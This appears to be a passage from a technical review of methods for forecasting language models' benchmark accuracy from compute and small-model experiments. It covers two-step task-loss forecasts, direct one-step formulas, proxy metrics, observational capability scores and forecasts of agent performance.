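Using less compute to train the small models makes the forecast worse. Bhagia and colleagues found that reducing it from 3.2% of the 7B model's compute to 0.1% raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the small set generally helped more than training the existing ones for longer. The same 16 small models, trained with only 0.45% of the compute of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, were also used to forecast its accuracy. These forecasts were worse overall, but were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

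Bhagia and colleagues also suggest spotting unreliable forecasts beforehand by measuring how much the task loss and accuracy of the largest of the small models vary over its last ten checkpoints. If these values change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, the points used for the fits are probably unreliable. Across ten tests, the variation in task loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7B model.

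This result depends heavily on Winogrande, one of two tests that Bhagia and colleagues left out of their main results because of noise. Winogrande had the noisiest task loss and by far the largest second-step error, 23.7%. Without it, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is only about 0.33. The correlation with the error of the complete forecast, which matters more to a developer, is also low, about 0.32 across all ten tests.

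Variation in accuracy looks somewhat more useful for predicting forecast error. Among the eight main tests, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge varied most as a share of their scores and had the largest relative errors in the complete forecast, while HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA varied least and had the smallest. BoolQ, the other test left out, is an exception. Its accuracy varied even more than OpenBookQA's, but the forecast was off by only 1.8%.

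### One forecast from many tests

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, from September 2026, forecasts the score on CORE by applying Meta's two steps to each test separately and then combining the results. CORE is a collection of 22 tests, scored so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score. The researchers dropped five tests on which their small models showed too little ability or no steady improvement. For each of the other 17, they fitted a power law from compute to the NLL of the correct answers, averaged per token, and a sigmoid from that NLL to accuracy. They averaged the 17 predicted scores and multiplied the result by 0.869, a factor fitted to the small models, to estimate the score on all 22.

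The researchers used the forecast to plan a training run, aiming to match the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3's estimated CORE score of 0.3852. Their curves indicated that a 7.4-billion-parameter model with a new design would come close. The model scored just 0.0028 above the forecast, slightly beating the GPT-3 estimate. Averaging over many tests may have helped by letting errors cancel. The run also used only eight times the compute of the largest model in the fits, a much shorter extrapolation than Meta or Bhagia and colleagues made.

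## When the forecast fails, and other ways to make it

Task loss measures only the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options. In June 2024, a month before Meta published its forecast, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this dependence weakens the connection between compute and accuracy.

### How wrong options weaken the link

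Researchers tested models from five families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated how closely the models' results on each question correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

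Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the three wrong options. The model answers correctly if each wrong option has 0.2, but wrongly if one of them has the full 0.6. The NLL of the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases. In the real results, cases with the same probability on the correct option could differ by several orders of magnitude in the probability on the wrong options. The Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far all the probabilities are from a perfect answer, was hardly more predictable than the correct option's share of the total.

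Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a whole test, because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. Meta's second step, which predicts average accuracy from average loss, can still work as long as the fluctuations affect accuracy by about the same amount in all models with the same task loss.

A question's margin is the logarithm of the correct option's probability minus the logarithm of the most probable wrong option's probability. The model is right when the margin is above zero. If the margins of a test's questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model gets 25% of the questions right when the average margin is −0.67, 50% when it is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2. So if the average margin rises steadily as task loss falls, accuracy follows an S-curve, even though nobody can predict which questions the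 next model will get right.

For the small models that Bhagia and colleagues trained, the points for all four model sizes lay close to a single sigmoid on each test, with average fitting errors of 0.4% to 2.6%. The curve would move if new training data made all the answer options more likely, including the wrong ones. Task loss would then fall without widening the margin between right and wrong answers, and the forecast would be too high.

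### How many tests follow a simple curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the results of Gadre's team on 46 tests and found a predictable trend in only 18 (39%). They counted a test as predictable if its score lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. On the other 28 tests, scores changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit, fell as the loss improved, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

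The 39% doesn't measure how often Meta's method works, partly because the loss was for general text rather than for the correct answers. Lourie and colleagues also counted a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise as irregular, because a sigmoid is hard to extrapolate. Meta's second curve is a sigmoid, so a test that followed it perfectly could be among the 28 irregular ones. But a sigmoid can't describe scores that rise and then fall, and Gadre's team found such scores on well-known tests.

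Some of the irregularity came from the experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tests with those from a second set of models. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first set but seemed to have none in the second, because the second set's losses covered too narrow a range.

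The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another when loss was measured on web text, but later when it was measured on computer code. Task loss avoids this choice because it is measured on text from the test.

### Whether different models share one curve

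Meta fitted its sigmoid to Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which differed in both training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The difference in data is probably the more serious problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from *LLMs on the Line* (2025) that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or tokenizer.

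That evidence concerns loss on general text, and task loss should be less sensitive to changes in the training data. If the Llama 3 data taught more school science, both the task loss and the score would improve. But new data can also change the score at a given task loss. For example, training text full of quizzes might teach a model to pick the right letter without making the full answer much more likely.

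In the invented example of Meta's method, the forecast accuracy was 96%. If the true midpoint of the sigmoid for models trained on the new data were 1.245 instead of 1.265, the same task loss would give 90%. Meta's actual forecast was only slightly low, so any shift in the curve was either small or offset by an error in the first step.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports a test of S-shaped curves that predict accuracy from loss on general text. The curves' errors were about four times larger on other model families than on new runs of the models used for fitting. Some models in the other families were also much larger, and one had a different architecture, so different data may explain only part of the increase.

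The first step also has a weakness, because very small models are sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes fitting scaling laws to the general loss of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale produced no usable law, and an accurate one required 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, with 28.1% of the combinations coming close to the best loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 7.9% at 4 million.

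Meta's small models started at 40 million parameters. If the smallest ones had been badly tuned, their task loss would have been too high, which would have made the line through the points too steep and the accuracy forecast for the large model too high. But Meta adjusted the learning rate to each model's size, and its forecast was too low.

### Predicting accuracy in one step

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, leave out task loss altogether and predict accuracy directly from compute. They first correct the accuracy for guessing:

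Q′ = (Q − Q₀) / (1 − Q₀)

Here Q is the accuracy and Q₀ is the score from guessing, so Q′ is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. They estimated Q₀ for the multiple-choice tests from the average score of ten tiny models. They then fitted

−log Q′ = A / C^α

where C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each test.

This simple formula also gives an S-curve. Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option test at 10²¹ FLOPs and a larger one scores 55% at 10²² (these numbers are invented). Q′ then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and −log Q′ falls 43%, from 1.61 to 0.92. If −log Q′ falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, the formula predicts scores of 29% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 70% at 10²³ and 81% at 10²⁴. From 10²⁰ to 10²⁴, the four successive tenfold increases add 11, 15, 15 and 11 points.

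Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, training models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main comparison, they used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. They left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing because these results were noisy. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%. Two-step forecasts on the same data, which first predicted the NLL of the answers, had an error of 6.4% when the second step used a sigmoid and 6.7% when it used a straight line.

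They say these averages cover all twelve of their tests, but the 2.0% exactly matches the average for just five multiple-choice ones: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, PIQA and SciQ, another science test. Over all twelve, the direct formula's average relative error was 4.7%. It was 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test, although the absolute error on LBPP was only 1.5 percentage points because scores were low.

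In Krajewski and colleagues' averages, the direct formula fitted the small models better than the two-step method did, although they say that the two-step method often fitted better. The direct formula had a typical error of 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for the two-step method with a sigmoid. Some of the two-step method's disadvantage may therefore come from a poor fit to the small models, not from compounding errors.

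Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. When they merged their two formulas into one that predicted accuracy directly from parameters and data, the forecasts were off by more than 30 points on average. But the two experiments were very different.

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Bhagia and colleagues, one-step fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients fitted for each test | 2 | 7 |
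| Models | Runs from a set of 130 | 16 small models |
| Tokens per parameter in the models being forecast | 20 | About 380 and 570 |
| Small models close to guessing | Left out | Kept |
| Increase in compute from largest small model | Up to 6.7 times | About 80 and 200 times |
| Average error | 2.0% of the score | More than 30 points |

Fitting seven coefficients to 16 points can easily produce a bad fit. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula gave model size no effect, which is clearly wrong. The one-step fit did worse than the two-step method on only four of the eight tests, so those four must account for nearly all of the average error. The result is good evidence against that particular formula but weak evidence against predicting accuracy directly.

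The comparison also shows a practical advantage of having two steps, which is that the second can use more data. Bhagia and colleagues could fit their sigmoid to checkpoints as well as finished models, but their one-step fit could use only finished models. Meta relied on the same advantage when it used Llama 2 models only in its second step.

A direct formula works for tests without a fixed set of options, where it may be unclear which answer's probability to measure. Krajewski and colleagues extended theirs to programming problems on which a model gets several attempts. They also made a version with separate terms for parameters and data, like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for loss. Its average error was 6.4% on a test set that combined larger models with models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. That figure is a fairer guide to over-trained models than the 2.0%, but 160 tokens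 per parameter is still far below the 7B model's 570.

Patel and colleagues found that, within a single training run, they could predict accuracy about as well from the amount of training as from the loss on web text. Over an 18-fold increase in compute, the average error on ten tests was 5.5 points using the amount of training and 5.9 points using the loss. They did not test predictions from the loss on the correct answers.

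None of these comparisons extrapolates nearly as far as Meta's 3,800-fold increase in compute. For a 6.7-fold increase, the direct formula is probably the better first choice for multiple-choice tests, because it is simple and has done well on data from many training runs. Nobody has shown which approach is better for much larger increases.

### Replacing the task loss

Other researchers have kept an intermediate step but looked for a more informative measure than average loss. Patel and colleagues use worked solutions to measure, for example, whether the correct next token is among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model is. They average each of ten such measures in eight ways, such as giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model is unsure. The resulting 80 possible proxy metrics can show progress even when the model still can't solve the problem.

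In the 18-fold extrapolation, the chosen proxies had an average error of 2.4 points, but they beat both alternatives on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, the proxy missed by 6.9 points while the curve based on the amount of training was almost exactly right. All the results came from one model with 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether proxies can be extrapolated from small models to large ones.

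The same measures may be more useful for choosing training data, a task for which Meta also used its own forecasts. Patel and colleagues used very small models to compare 25 collections of text. A single proxy predicted which of two collections was better more than 85% of the time, using about 1/100,000 of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model. The small models' test scores required roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach similar reliability.

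*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) trains a neural network on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of its training and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of text. It then predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

The neural network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the model's true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network and the record of earlier scores, and only 10% from the individual token probabilities. The network also gives a range for each forecast, which helps a developer decide how far to trust it. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

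The network needs scores from early in a training run, so unlike Meta's method, it can't help a developer decide whether to start one. For Llama 3 405B, the first 20% of training would have taken about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than nine times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B.

### Capability scores and forecasts for agents

People outside the large developers rarely have a series of small models trained on the same data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They combined each model's scores on standard tests into three capability scores, weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For 77 models that had not been further trained as assistants, the first score alone explained nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together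 explained about 97%.

This method also has two steps, but it uses capability scores in place of task loss. Within each model family, the first capability score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differs between families. Ten times the compute adds 0.52 to the score in the Llama 2 family and only 0.17 in the older Pythia family. A sigmoid shared by all the families then converts the scores into accuracy on a new test. The method therefore allows for differences in training data in the first step but assumes they don't matter in the second.

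Ruan and colleagues tried it on four tasks that Wei's team had described as emergent. They fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. Typical errors were about 6 to 11 points using capability scores and 11 to 35 using compute alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, many of which had not been released when the formulas were published. They report that the predictions held up well.

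These checks used the new models' actual scores on the standard tests. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to predict those scores from compute, which reintroduces the error of the first step. Ruan and colleagues accept that their method doesn't transfer directly to planning a training run. The method can also give inaccurate forecasts if a model has seen test questions during training, since this would raise its capability scores without making it more capable.

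The method is more useful for tests that are expensive to run, such as tests of agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models' agent scores and used them to predict the strongest models' scores. On AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, the typical error for GPT-4 and Claude 2 was about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, a similar collection, the forecast for GPT-4 was off by about 6 points. Scores on the programming test HumanEval had the largest weight in both forecasts.

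*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's release date instead of compute. The first step predicts the model's Elo rating, which comes from people's judgements in head-to-head comparisons between models, and the second predicts the benchmark score from that rating. The researchers compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models before applying this one to agents. It predicted that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and that general-purpose agents with little effort put into their tools and prompts would score 54%.

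Outsiders can forecast from the release date even when developers keep their training compute secret. But this method assumes that progress will continue at its past pace, and developers can't use it to estimate the gain from a larger training run. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that their forecasts may be too low because they don't account for recent gains from giving models more computing time to work on a task.
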